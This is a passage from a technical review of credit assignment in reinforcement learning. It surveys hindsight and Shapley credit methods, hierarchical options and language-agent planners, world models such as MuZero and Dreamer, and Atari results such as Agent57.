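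The rule also worked across two long delays in a single episode, where the agent had to take a key, later use it to see a colour, and later still match that colour. In another task, the agent could touch three objects early on to learn which were valuable. It usually touched all three, while the same agent without the rule touched about one.

Temporal Value Transport depends on a memory that already retrieves useful events, and recalling an event is not evidence that it caused the reward. In the passive task, the agent recalls the coloured square, so the rule would also reward whatever the agent was doing when it saw the square. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that the method isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy. On a set of standard tasks without long delays, it generally did about as well as the memory agent alone, though it did slightly worse on one. It could also fail on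 the early-choice problem, because the current state always shows the choice, so the agent has no need to recall step 1.

*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier states. The agent then receives a state's learned contribution as an extra reward as soon as it reaches that state. The agent must succeed often enough for the model to learn these contributions, and a sum represents a reward poorly when it requires two earlier events together. The method solved Atari Skiing 25 times faster than the best published agent. This is stronger evidence than a result from a purpose-built maze, but it comes from only one game.

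A better memory does not by itself link an action to a delayed reward. Ni and colleagues, whose transformers remembered observations from 1,500 steps earlier, tested this with two nearly identical mazes. Each was a long corridor ending in a fork, and a signal near the start showed which way to turn. In the passive maze the agent began at the signal. In the active maze it began one step to the right and had to go left first, a move that affected its total reward only at the last step. Adding that move made both transformers and LSTMs fail when the corridor took 250 steps. The agents still reached the fork, so exploring the corridor was not the problem. Transformers did better than LSTMs at delays of around 100 steps, and adding layers helped at that range but not at longer delays.

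### Judging actions in hindsight

A value function predicts what will follow an action. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reverse the question and estimate which action the agent probably took, given what happened later. If $h_k(a \mid s, s')$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it was in state $s'$ after $k$ steps, Bayes' rule gives

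$$\frac{h_k(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps} \mid s, a)}{P(s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps} \mid s)}$$

Suppose an agent takes a shortcut 10% of the time, but 30% of the episodes that reach the goal after a given number of steps began with the shortcut. The ratio of 30% to 10% is 3, so taking the shortcut makes reaching the goal at that step three times as likely as under the usual policy. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference.

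Harutyunyan and colleagues use the ratio to weight each later reward:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, s_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

The average covers all episodes from $s$, including those where the agent took a different action, so one episode can update the values of every action, not just the one taken. In the corresponding formula for the advantage, the weight is the ratio minus 1, so rewards that the action did not affect get zero weight and add no noise.

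The agent first has to learn $h_k$ by guessing its past actions from later states. This is usually easier than predicting whole future states, because there are fewer actions than states. But $h_k$ depends on the policy, so the agent has to keep relearning it as the policy improves.

The method also depends on what information the state contains. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a short chain in which the first action determined a final reward of +1 or −1, with random rewards in between. The states in the middle looked the same after either action, so their ratios were 1 and the random rewards cancelled out. The method was less affected by the noise than the alternatives they tested.

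In the early-choice problem, however, every later state shows which choice the agent made. After the agent goes right, the ratio is 2 for right and 0 for left at every step, so all hundred random rewards still enter the update, and the update is the same as the plain policy gradient's.

A second version of the method uses a similar ratio, with the total return in place of a later state. It worked in a test that hid the states, where the first version failed. But on the noisy chain it did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because it had to learn the distribution of the noise. All of these tests were small, and Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger networks and tasks to future work.

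Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) addressed the problem of overly informative states in *Would I Have Gotten That Reward?*. Their method, COCOA, estimates how an action changes the chance of a particular reward, or of a learned description of the rewarding event, rather than of an exact state. In the early-choice problem, the random rewards at steps 2 to 100 are equally likely after either action, so only the reward at step 101 would affect the action's credit. This requires the model to have learned, from noisy examples, that this reward's distribution depends on the choice. A learned description that leaves out a relevant difference will give the wrong credit.

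*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses hindsight to remove luck from the return. A network summarises the rest of the episode as $\Phi_t$ (unrelated to the shaping potential), and the credit for an action is

$$G_t - \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t, \Phi_t\,\right]$$

The summary must contain no information about the action beyond what the state already gives. Otherwise, the subtraction removes some of the action's effect. In the early-choice problem, a good summary would be the sum of the random rewards from step 2 to step 100. Subtracting their effect would reduce the noise in the return from a standard deviation of 10 to 1. The summary cannot include the reward at step 101, because that reward depends on the choice. The agent therefore has to learn which later events its action did not influence, which is a large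 part of the credit assignment problem.

### Separating skill from luck

Li and colleagues argue that all these methods can still fail to separate skill from luck. In their example, the first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the agent gets 1 point only if its last action is right. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides whether it gets a point. When the coin toss succeeds, the last action deserves no credit, and the first action deserves less than it would for a success on the skill branch. Of the methods they compared, only their own assigned credit correctly at both steps.

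The method replays an episode in a simulator with some of the actions replaced. If $Z$ is the set of replaced actions, $f(Z)$ is the original return minus the return of the replay. The credit for the action at step $t$ is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the effect of adding the action to every possible set of other actions:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big]$$

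Suppose an agent earns 1 point by picking up a key and opening a door, and replacing either action loses the point. If we judge each action separately, each appears to be worth the whole point. The Shapley value gives each action half a point, because replacing the second action makes no difference once the first has been replaced. The credits always add up to the difference between the original return and the return with every action replaced. Li and colleagues prove that learning from these credits preserves the best policy.

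An episode of 100 actions has $2^{100}$ subsets of actions, so the method samples them, sometimes only one per episode. The credit also depends on what replaces the actions. Li and colleagues calculated credits along a successful path in a small key-and-door maze. When random actions replaced the original ones, nearly every step received credit. When the replacements came from a policy that could already walk to the goal but didn't account for walls, the steps after the door received almost none.

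Li and colleagues compared their Shapley method with PPO, the plain policy gradient and eight credit assignment methods, including RUDDER, Synthetic Returns, COCOA and both versions of hindsight credit assignment. On a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck task, several of these did as well or better without added noise. When random rewards with a standard deviation of 3 were added at every step, the Shapley method did best.

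They also tested a combination lock in which every step offered a smaller reward for giving up. Each method started with one successful episode, so none had to find the solution by chance. Only the Shapley method, combined with a memory that replayed the most important parts of episodes, still worked on locks longer than 10 steps, and it too did worse on the longest locks, which had up to 25 steps. When many actions are replaced, almost every replay fails, so the replays give little information about any one action. The method used 16 replays per episode on this task and did not reduce the total amount of simulation.

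In a third test, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, as in the early-choice problem, and each step had a random reward with a standard deviation of 10. The Shapley method succeeded in every run, compared with about 58% of runs for the plain policy gradient and 5% for PPO. Much of its advantage in noisy tasks comes from reusing the same random events in the replay, so they cancel in the comparison.

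The published procedure, however, reuses a random event only where the replay matches the original state and action. In the early-choice problem, the state records the choice, so a replay with a different choice never returns to an original state. The replay therefore draws a hundred new random rewards, which doubles the variance of the comparison instead of reducing it. The procedure also needs a simulator that can restart an episode from any state. Li and colleagues trained agents only on these small tasks and list Atari games and simulated robots as future work.

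## Do subgoals and multi-step actions shorten the problem?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning reduces the number of decisions across which an agent must assign credit. It lets one choice cover many steps, such as "go to the door" in place of twenty separate movements.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a multi-step action an *option*. An option consists of a set of states in which the agent can start it, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, turns the knob, and stops once the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose between ordinary actions and longer options.

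Suppose the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$, and the option ends $k$ steps later in state $s'$. A version of Q-learning then updates the option's value by

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\,\Big[\,r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\,\Big]$$

where $r$ is the discounted sum of the rewards collected along the way. The discount still applies to every step, so a distant reward loses just as much weight however few decisions lie in between.

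If the agent in the early-choice problem uses ten-step options after its first choice, the remaining 100 decisions become 10. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra point reaches the first choice in the 11th episode in which the agent goes right, instead of the 101st. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate gets halfway to the correct value after about 107 such episodes instead of 1,000. But the return still contains all hundred random rewards, so comparing average returns still takes 800 episodes of each action. Ten-step returns would speed up learning by the same amount without options.

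Options can help more when the reward is hard to find. An agent that plays at random needs about a million episodes to open a silent combination lock with 20 binary choices. Suppose each option makes five of these choices, and the agent picks at random between one right option and one wrong one at each of the four stages. It then succeeds one time in 16. If it could pick any of the 32 possible sequences at each stage, its chance would again be about one in a million ($1/32^4$). The gain comes entirely from the designer excluding the other sequences, and the agent can never open the lock if the designer excludes the right one.

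Sutton and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They wrote options that took the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. When the goal was itself a hallway, a planner using these options had accurate values for every cell after two rounds of updates, while ordinary actions spread accurate values by only one cell per round. When the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent with only the hallway options could only run between hallways until it happened to reach the goal. It learned quickly at first but ended up worse than an agent with ordinary actions. Giving the agent both kinds of action solved the problem, though the advantage over ordinary actions alone was smaller than when the goal was a hallway.

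### Managers and workers

In *feudal* reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993, a manager sets subgoals and a worker learns to reach them. The manager learns from the task's reward, while the worker gets a separate reward for progress towards the current subgoal. If the manager sets a new subgoal every $c$ steps, the worker gets useful feedback within those steps even when the task's reward is far away.

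In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a subgoal $g_t$ is a direction in the network's learned representation of the state. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, gives the manager's update as

$$\nabla d_{\cos}(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t)\,\Big[\,Q^{\text{manager}}(s_t,g_t) - V^{\text{manager}}(s_t)\,\Big]$$

The function $d_{\cos}$ measures how closely the subgoal aligns with the change over the next $c$ steps. If the agent moved north and did better than expected, the manager learns to set subgoals closer to north. Developers could instead train the manager on gradients passed back from the worker, but the subgoals would then be internal signals with no particular meaning. The two levels can also have different discount factors, so the manager can give more weight to distant rewards while the worker gives most weight to rewards in the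 next few steps.

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, which uses a simpler kind of subgoal, a desired change in the observed state. The worker's reward is the negative of the remaining distance to the subgoal. If the subgoal is three metres east and the robot moves one metre east, the reward is −2, and the subgoal becomes two metres east.

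The worker changes during training, so the same subgoal can have different results. Early on, "three metres east" may make the robot fall over, and later it may make the robot walk. The manager therefore can't learn reliably from old records of what followed a subgoal. HIRO corrects each record by considering ten possible subgoals, including the original and the change that actually happened. It keeps the one that makes the recorded actions most likely under the current worker. The method learned tasks such as pushing a block out of the way from a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of real time.

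Another method, option-critic, learns the options and how to choose among them together, without setting subgoals. Nachum and colleagues note that it often loses its hierarchy. Either the options stop after every step, or one option runs for the whole episode. Developers usually have to add penalties to prevent this.

### Why does hierarchy help?

If the agent can see the full state, a "flat" policy that chooses every action separately can be as good as any hierarchy. Any benefit of hierarchy must therefore come from easier learning. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) investigates which part of learning becomes easier. In its four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside, push a small block to a target, or push the block to a target in a maze. Hierarchical agents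 did well, while flat agents made almost no progress.

To separate exploration from credit assignment, the researchers trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. The shadow agent took 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and 70% from its own, so it no longer had to find the reward unaided. With three-step returns, it did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the corridor. A flat agent with multi-step returns but only its own experience still failed. HIRO evidently helped mainly through the experience it collected.

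Nachum and colleagues then gave flat agents a similar way of exploring. The first method trained one policy to earn the task's reward and another to reach random places, and switched between them every few steps. The second trained five policies on the task's reward and switched among them. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Switching every step usually worked worse, because the robot needs to follow one policy for a while to reach new places.

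Nachum and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration. It also helped training, but only in the way multi-step returns do. When they varied how many steps each of the manager's training updates covered, any number above one was enough, and larger numbers showed no consistent advantage.

These experiments are weaker evidence about long delays. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, HIRO learned the corridor and obstacle tasks with a reward for approaching the target, so the robot could get feedback before the end of the task. The 2019 study also used only positions on the floor as subgoals, which suits walking and pushing. Nachum and colleagues caution that other designs and tasks could give different results, and they did not test whether skills learned on one task help with another.

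*Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2020) reaches a more favourable conclusion about credit assignment. Its agent chose among effects it had already learned to produce, instead of among single actions. It learned each of three increasingly complex tasks in about 30 minutes, while the baseline took longer each time and failed on the hardest. However, learning the effects beforehand could also have made exploration easier, and the experiment had no equivalent of the shadow agent to separate that benefit from better credit assignment.

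*On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that hierarchical agents generally did better than flat ones, but that each added level helped less than the one before. Random exploration also became less reliable as each decision covered more steps.

### Choosing the subgoals

If hierarchy helps mostly through exploration, its benefit depends heavily on where the subgoals lead. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) tested many sets of *macro-actions*, which are fixed sequences of actions, on a grid. Depending on the set, a randomly exploring agent drifted towards the reward or away from it, and the amount of experience needed to learn the task varied across seven orders of magnitude.

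Learned subgoals can be wrong too. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2021) trained a network to propose subgoals for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. On small boards, where the researchers could calculate the true distance to a solution, slightly more than 65% of the subgoals brought the player closer to one. Another 17% moved the player further away, and 5% led to unsolvable positions. Subgoals of this last kind would do more damage if the worker reliably reached them. SHARSA, described earlier, reduces the risk of unreachable subgoals by proposing states that its dataset suggests are reachable, but those states can still be bad subgoals.

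### Planners and executors in language agents

Language agents face the same problem when a task takes many actions. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that required the same rules and reasoning but different numbers of actions. Longer tasks made training severely unstable even though no single decision was harder. Kim and colleagues stabilised training by letting the model bundle several steps into one action or dividing the task into subgoals. Both changes improved performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation. Models trained with shorter horizons also did better on longer, unseen versions of the tasks.

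*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) found a similar problem in Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 actions. As this minimum rose, the agent earned less reward and the results of its attempts varied less, so it had less to learn from. An agent that gets each move right 95% of the time would finish only 46% of fifteen-move puzzles. Bundling the fifteen moves into five actions would raise that figure only if the model also learned to make the moves more accurately, because all fifteen still have to be right.

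Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *HiMAC*, train a single language model to act as both planner and executor. The planner writes a list of subgoals in ordinary language, and the executor works through them. Training alternates between two phases:

1. The model writes several plans for the same task, and the executor tries each one. Training makes the plans with better results more likely, updating only on the words of the plans.
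2. The model takes the best of those plans and makes several attempts to carry it out. Training then updates only on the actions, so differences in the results reflect execution rather than planning.

The table compares success rates with those of two flat methods: GRPO, introduced earlier, and GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. The GiGPO figures are for the better of its two versions. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop is a simulated shopping site. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

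| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | HiMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 86.7% | 89.9% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 67.4% | 83.4% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 75.2% | 84.1% |
| Sokoban, 7 billion | 83.9% | 82.8% | 87.5% |

The improvement on WebShop is large, but on ALFWorld with the larger model, HiMAC leads GiGPO by only 1.3 points. That is less than the 3.5-point spread Jin and colleagues report for HiMAC across three runs. HiMAC also needed nearly as many training iterations as GiGPO to reach the target success rates, about 220 compared with 230 on WebShop.

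Much of the benefit depended on alternating the phases. When Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter planner and executor at the same time, success fell to 85.3% on ALFWorld and 74.8% on WebShop, no better than GiGPO without any hierarchy. HIRO's corrections address the same difficulty, which is that each level learns while the other changes. Alternation reduces this difficulty but can't remove it entirely here, because the two roles share parameters and an update to one can change the other. The experiments also don't show how much of the gain came from better exploration and how much from better credit assignment, since the flat comparison removes both.

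### When should a subgoal end?

HiMAC's executor decides when it has finished a subgoal. Giving each subgoal a fixed number of steps instead lowered success by about four points on both ALFWorld and WebShop, because some subgoals, such as finding an object in a cluttered room, take longer than others. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) set the same upper threshold of eight steps per subgoal in both environments. Late in training, 90% of subgoals lasted no more than about 8.3 steps on ALFWorld and 5.4 on WebShop, so the threshold affected only ALFWorld. Overly strict penalties on subgoal length can make an agent keep following an outdated plan.

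A model can also output several actions at once, called an *action chunk*, and see the results only after the environment has carried them out. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Act More, Decide Less*, found that GRPO did not reliably learn how long these chunks should be. The model either went back to single actions or produced sequences so long that they hurt its success rate, much like option-critic's two failures. A single reward at the end depends only on whether the whole attempt worked, so the model can't tell from it where it should have stopped to observe the results.

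Their method, SPACE, gets this information from successful attempts. The model divides each success into phases and writes a short program with a reusable routine for each phase. In some training episodes the model can call these routines, and each routine's actions become an example of a chunk with a sensible end. The model learns from these examples as well as from its own chunks, and doesn't need the programs after training.

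SPACE also discounts the final reward once per model decision, not once per action. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 40 actions away keeps 13% of its weight if the model chooses each action separately, but 66% if it chooses them in eight chunks of five. Unlike the update for options, this extends how far ahead the agent looks, but it also favours longer chunks.

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text-based virtual laboratory, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It improved success rates by 7.0% to 31.3% over the strongest baseline in each setting and reduced the number of decisions by 7.4% to 78.9%. It also matched the strongest baseline's final performance with about a quarter of the training steps. But SPACE can learn where to end a chunk only after the agent has succeeded, so it has no examples to learn from on tasks the agent never completes.

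## Can a learned model stand in for waiting?

An agent can avoid some of the waiting if it learns a *model* of its environment, which takes a state and an action and predicts the reward and the next state. The agent can learn the model from single steps, without knowing how any episode ended. It can then chain predictions to work out where an action leads.

In the early-choice problem, one-step TD needs 101 episodes in which the agent goes right to carry the extra point back to the first choice. With a model, the agent needs only one such episode. It starts at the last step and works backwards, setting the value of each state to the predicted reward plus the value of the next state. The point reaches the first choice after 101 of these updates.

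The noise remains, however. If the model predicts rewards separately for the states that follow left and right, the agent has to add up a hundred noisy averages for each and still needs 800 episodes of each action. If the model has learned that the rewards at steps 2 to 100 are the same after either choice, those rewards cancel out, and 8 episodes are enough. A model therefore saves the most data when it can apply what it learned in one state to others.

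### Dyna

Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, introduced Dyna, which mixes real steps with imagined ones, meaning steps that the model predicts. After each real step, the Dyna-Q version does the following:

1. Update the value of the action just taken, using the observed reward and next state.
2. Store the observed result in the model.
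3. Pick a state and action from earlier experience, and apply the same update to the result that the model predicts. Repeat this several times.

The order of the imagined updates affects how many the agent needs. In the early-choice problem, an update is useful only if the extra point has already reached the next state. If the agent picks among its 101 stored steps at random, it needs about 10,000 updates to carry the point back, compared with 101 in backward order. In either case, the agent uses more computation instead of more experience.

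### MuZero

Other agents use a model to search ahead before they act. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, searched using the actual rules of each game. MuZero replaced the rules with a learned model (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and policies rather than the board or the screen. One part turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. A second part takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third part predicts the value of a hidden state and a policy for it. In training, the model runs five steps ahead along a recorded sequence of actions and learns to match the rewards that followed, the returns, and the policies that the search produced at those steps. The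 hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't help with these predictions.

To choose a move, MuZero runs 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari games. Each simulation follows promising actions through the tree of positions explored so far and adds one new hidden state. It then uses the estimated value of that state to update the values of the actions that led there.

MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero at Go. Its model also worked as well as the true rules when each search took 10 seconds, about a hundred times as long as the searches in training. In Atari, extra search helped much less and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate.

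MuZero's search usually stops long before the end of the game, so it relies on a value estimate to predict the result from there. In board games, MuZero trains this estimate on the final result, which is a Monte Carlo target. The model improves the choice of moves, but the agent still has to finish games to learn about distant results. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each episode by repeating the search on old episodes with the latest network.

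### Dreamer

Dreamer uses its model to train a policy, and then acts without searching. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version. Its model compresses each observation into a short code, then predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. The policy and the model together generate imagined sequences of 16 steps, starting from states in recorded experience. The policy learns from these sequences while the agent keeps collecting real experience to improve the model.

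A critic estimates the rewards beyond the 16 imagined steps, and the training targets are λ-returns that combine the predicted rewards with the critic's values. Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997, which gives a look-ahead of about 333 steps. If rewards arrived at a steady rate, about 95% of the discounted return would lie beyond the imagined sequence, so long-range credit assignment depends mostly on the critic. Value estimates still have to propagate back from one short sequence to another, but this can happen in imagination, without further real steps.

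A learned model does not solve the problem of very long delays. In Atari Skiing, where the penalty comes late, Dreamer scored −29,965, well below the −17,098 of random play (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the paper).

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Dreamer's best-known result is in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, the agent must first obtain a series of items, from logs and planks to an iron pickaxe. It received 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, ending with the diamond. It also gained 0.01 points for each heart of health it recovered and lost 0.01 points for each heart it lost. Episodes ended when the agent died or after 36,000 steps (30 minutes of play).

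Hafner and colleagues ran the experiment ten times, for 100 million steps each. Every run found diamonds without human data, and each took nine days on one graphics processor. None of the other algorithms they tested found any. But even at the end of training, Dreamer got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that the model's lack of long-term memory may be one reason.

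The experiment also used an easier version of the game, in which the agent could craft an item with a single action and blocks broke within a few steps. Normally, a player has to hold down a button for hundreds of steps to break a block. An untrained policy choosing among 25 actions would hold it for 400 steps in a row with a probability of about $10^{-560}$.

The 12 rewards matter too, because a discount factor of 0.997 gives distant rewards little weight. A reward one minute away (1,200 steps) keeps about 3% of its weight, and one five minutes away keeps about a hundred-millionth. The reward for the diamond could therefore hardly have influenced the agent's first actions in an episode. Dreamer more plausibly learned over a series of shorter delays, each ending in its own reward.

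*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a newer version, Dreamer 4, which learned without playing the game. Its model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The policy first learned to imitate the players and then practised inside the model. In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, using ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and got a diamond in 0.7%. Practice inside the model improved on imitation at every stage, with larger gains for the harder items.

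The 0.7% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had human data, longer episodes and harder controls. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get a diamond. The researchers helped the agent with this long horizon by giving it a fixed sequence of smaller tasks, each with its own reward in training. Neither result shows an agent linking an early action to a single reward 24,000 steps later.

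### How prediction errors build up

Dreamer keeps its imagined sequences short because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If each predicted step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 100-step prediction is right throughout with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If a learned model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it predicts 1,000 steps in a row correctly is about 0.00004. To have a 90% chance of predicting 100 steps in a row correctly, the model would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

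Suppose a model of the early-choice problem loses track of the choice on 1% of imagined steps. It then predicts an average gain of about 0.37 points, instead of 1, for going right, as if the agent had discounted the point at $\gamma = 0.99$. In the earlier variant where left gives half a point immediately, the agent would wrongly choose left, and more practice inside the same model would not correct the mistake.

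In many tasks a prediction is only slightly off, and what matters is whether the error then grows. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound for environments without randomness. If the real and imagined sequences start in the same state and use the same actions, the gap between them after $k$ steps is at most

$$\epsilon\,\big(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error the model makes in one step, and $L$ is the largest factor by which the environment can multiply the difference between two states in one step. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the bound is 0.1 if $L = 0.9$, 1 if $L = 1$, and about 1,380 if $L = 1.1$. Long predictions can therefore work well in environments where small differences shrink over time.

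The bound assumes that the one-step error stays below $\epsilon$ in every state the sequences reach. Training a policy inside the model can break this assumption, because the policy learns to reach states where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this *model exploitation* and notes that it can get worse the more an agent plans with a flawed model.

### Shorter branches, longer jumps and backward models

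The usual remedy is to start from real states, simulate only a few steps, and use a value function to estimate the rewards after that. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), most methods simulate between 1 and 20 steps. This limits the model's errors, but the value function must still account for the long delay, with all the difficulties of bootstrapping. The paper's own method instead continues each simulated sequence until a measure of the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a value estimate keeps 82% of its weight after 20 steps but only 13% after 200, so errors in it matter much less in longer sequences.

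A model can also predict the result of several actions in a single jump. If each ten-action jump is right 99% of the time, a 100-step prediction needs only ten jumps, and all ten are right 90% of the time. A ten-step jump is harder to predict than a single step, so the real gain will usually be smaller. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) compared jumps of 1, 5, 10 and 25 actions. Up to 10, longer jumps reduced the error in 50-step and 100-step predictions and produced better policies. Jumps of 25 reduced the error further but did not improve the policy. This is because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, which makes values and policies harder to learn.

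*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports lower errors from a model that uses diffusion, a technique common in image generators, to predict a whole sequence at once. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies help but none eliminates the problem.

Another approach is to run a model backwards from a reward. A backward model predicts which state and action probably came before a given state, so it can generate many possible routes to a reward for the agent to learn from. Edwards and colleagues (2018) and Goyal and colleagues (2019) both used such models, and Pignatelli and colleagues cite their work as examples of assigning credit by planning. Backward models are useful when rewards are rare, because every generated sequence ends in a reward.

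Errors in backward models also build up, but they can do less harm. A wrong forward prediction gives a real state the wrong value, while a wrong backward prediction may give value to a state that doesn't exist, which the agent will never visit. But a backward model needs a known rewarding state to start from. The states that usually come before a given state also depend on the policy, so the model has to keep changing as the policy improves.

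### Consequences that nobody has observed

A model trained on short transitions can predict a long-run result that never appears in its data. This works only if every step leading to that result appears somewhere in the data and the state includes whatever information connects one step to the next.

Suppose a water company is deciding whether to treat its water, which wears away its pipes by 0.5 mm a year if left untreated. New pipes have walls 10 mm thick, and a pipe bursts when its wall gets thinner than 2 mm, so a new pipe lasts 16 years. The company has records of thousands of pipes, but none covers more than a year. If the records include pipes of every thickness, a model can learn both how fast walls wear and when pipes burst. Chaining its one-year predictions gives the correct lifetime of 16 years, although nobody has watched a pipe for that long. If the model overestimates the wear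 by 10%, it predicts a burst after about 14.5 years, which is close enough to be useful.

If the records cover only new pipes, the model can learn how fast walls wear but not what happens when they thin to 2 mm, no matter how many of these records it is trained on. The forecast also fails if the records include old pipes but leave out their age and thickness, because a worn pipe then looks the same as a new one. Nidadala and Guthi's short segments have a similar gap, since they leave out the choice that determined the reward.

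Dreamer 4 provides some evidence that a model can combine what it learns about actions in one setting with video of another. Minecraft has two regions, the Nether and the End, that look very different from the main world. A model trained without any video of the Nether predicted it poorly. Hafner and colleagues then added videos of both regions, without records of the players' actions there. The model applied what it had learned about actions in the main world, and gained 76% or 80% of the benefit of having all the action records, depending on the measure of image quality. These predictions covered only 16 frames, less than a second of play, so they don't test long chains.

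Dreamer 4's model also predicts from only the last 9.6 seconds, and the items in the player's inventory sometimes change in its predictions for no reason. A player needs iron to make an iron pickaxe, and may have collected it minutes earlier. If the iron disappears from the model's predictions, they can't link collecting it to making the pickaxe, even if the model's data include both.

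## What delays have game-playing agents mastered?

Game-playing agents have learned to act on consequences that arrive thousands of steps later. The best-known examples, from 2019 and 2020, all needed years of simulated play, and most also learned from extra rewards or human examples.

### Late and rare rewards in Atari

Skiing, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall remained difficult long after agents had overtaken people at most other Atari games. Skiing is mainly a problem of credit assignment. The player races downhill through a series of gates, and the reward comes only at the end, based on the total time plus five seconds for each missed gate. The other two games are mainly problems of exploration, because the player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first positive reward.

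*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set. The agent learns 32 policies together, each with its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its own bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The policies with the smallest bonuses have the highest discount factors. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a policy, favouring those that have recently earned high undiscounted scores. On Skiing, it soon settled on a high discount factor.

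The Skiing score appears to be the time in hundredths of a second. If so, a run at the human benchmark of −4,337 takes at most 43 seconds, or about 650 decisions. A penalty 650 steps away keeps 14% of its weight at a discount factor of 0.997, the earlier default, and 94% at 0.9999. Agent57 scored −4,203, but it needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, to pass the benchmark. It had passed the human benchmark on 51 of the games within 5 billion frames. Badia and colleagues attribute the slow progress on Skiing to the high discount factor, which makes returns noisier.

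Their other experiments help separate credit assignment from exploration. One agent had no bonus for unfamiliar situations but could choose its discount factor for each game. It scored −3,851 on Skiing, at least as good as Agent57, but 0 on Pitfall, where Agent57 scored 18,756. When the researchers fixed the discount factor at 0.9999 for every game, training became unstable. MuZero scored −29,968 on Skiing, far below random play.

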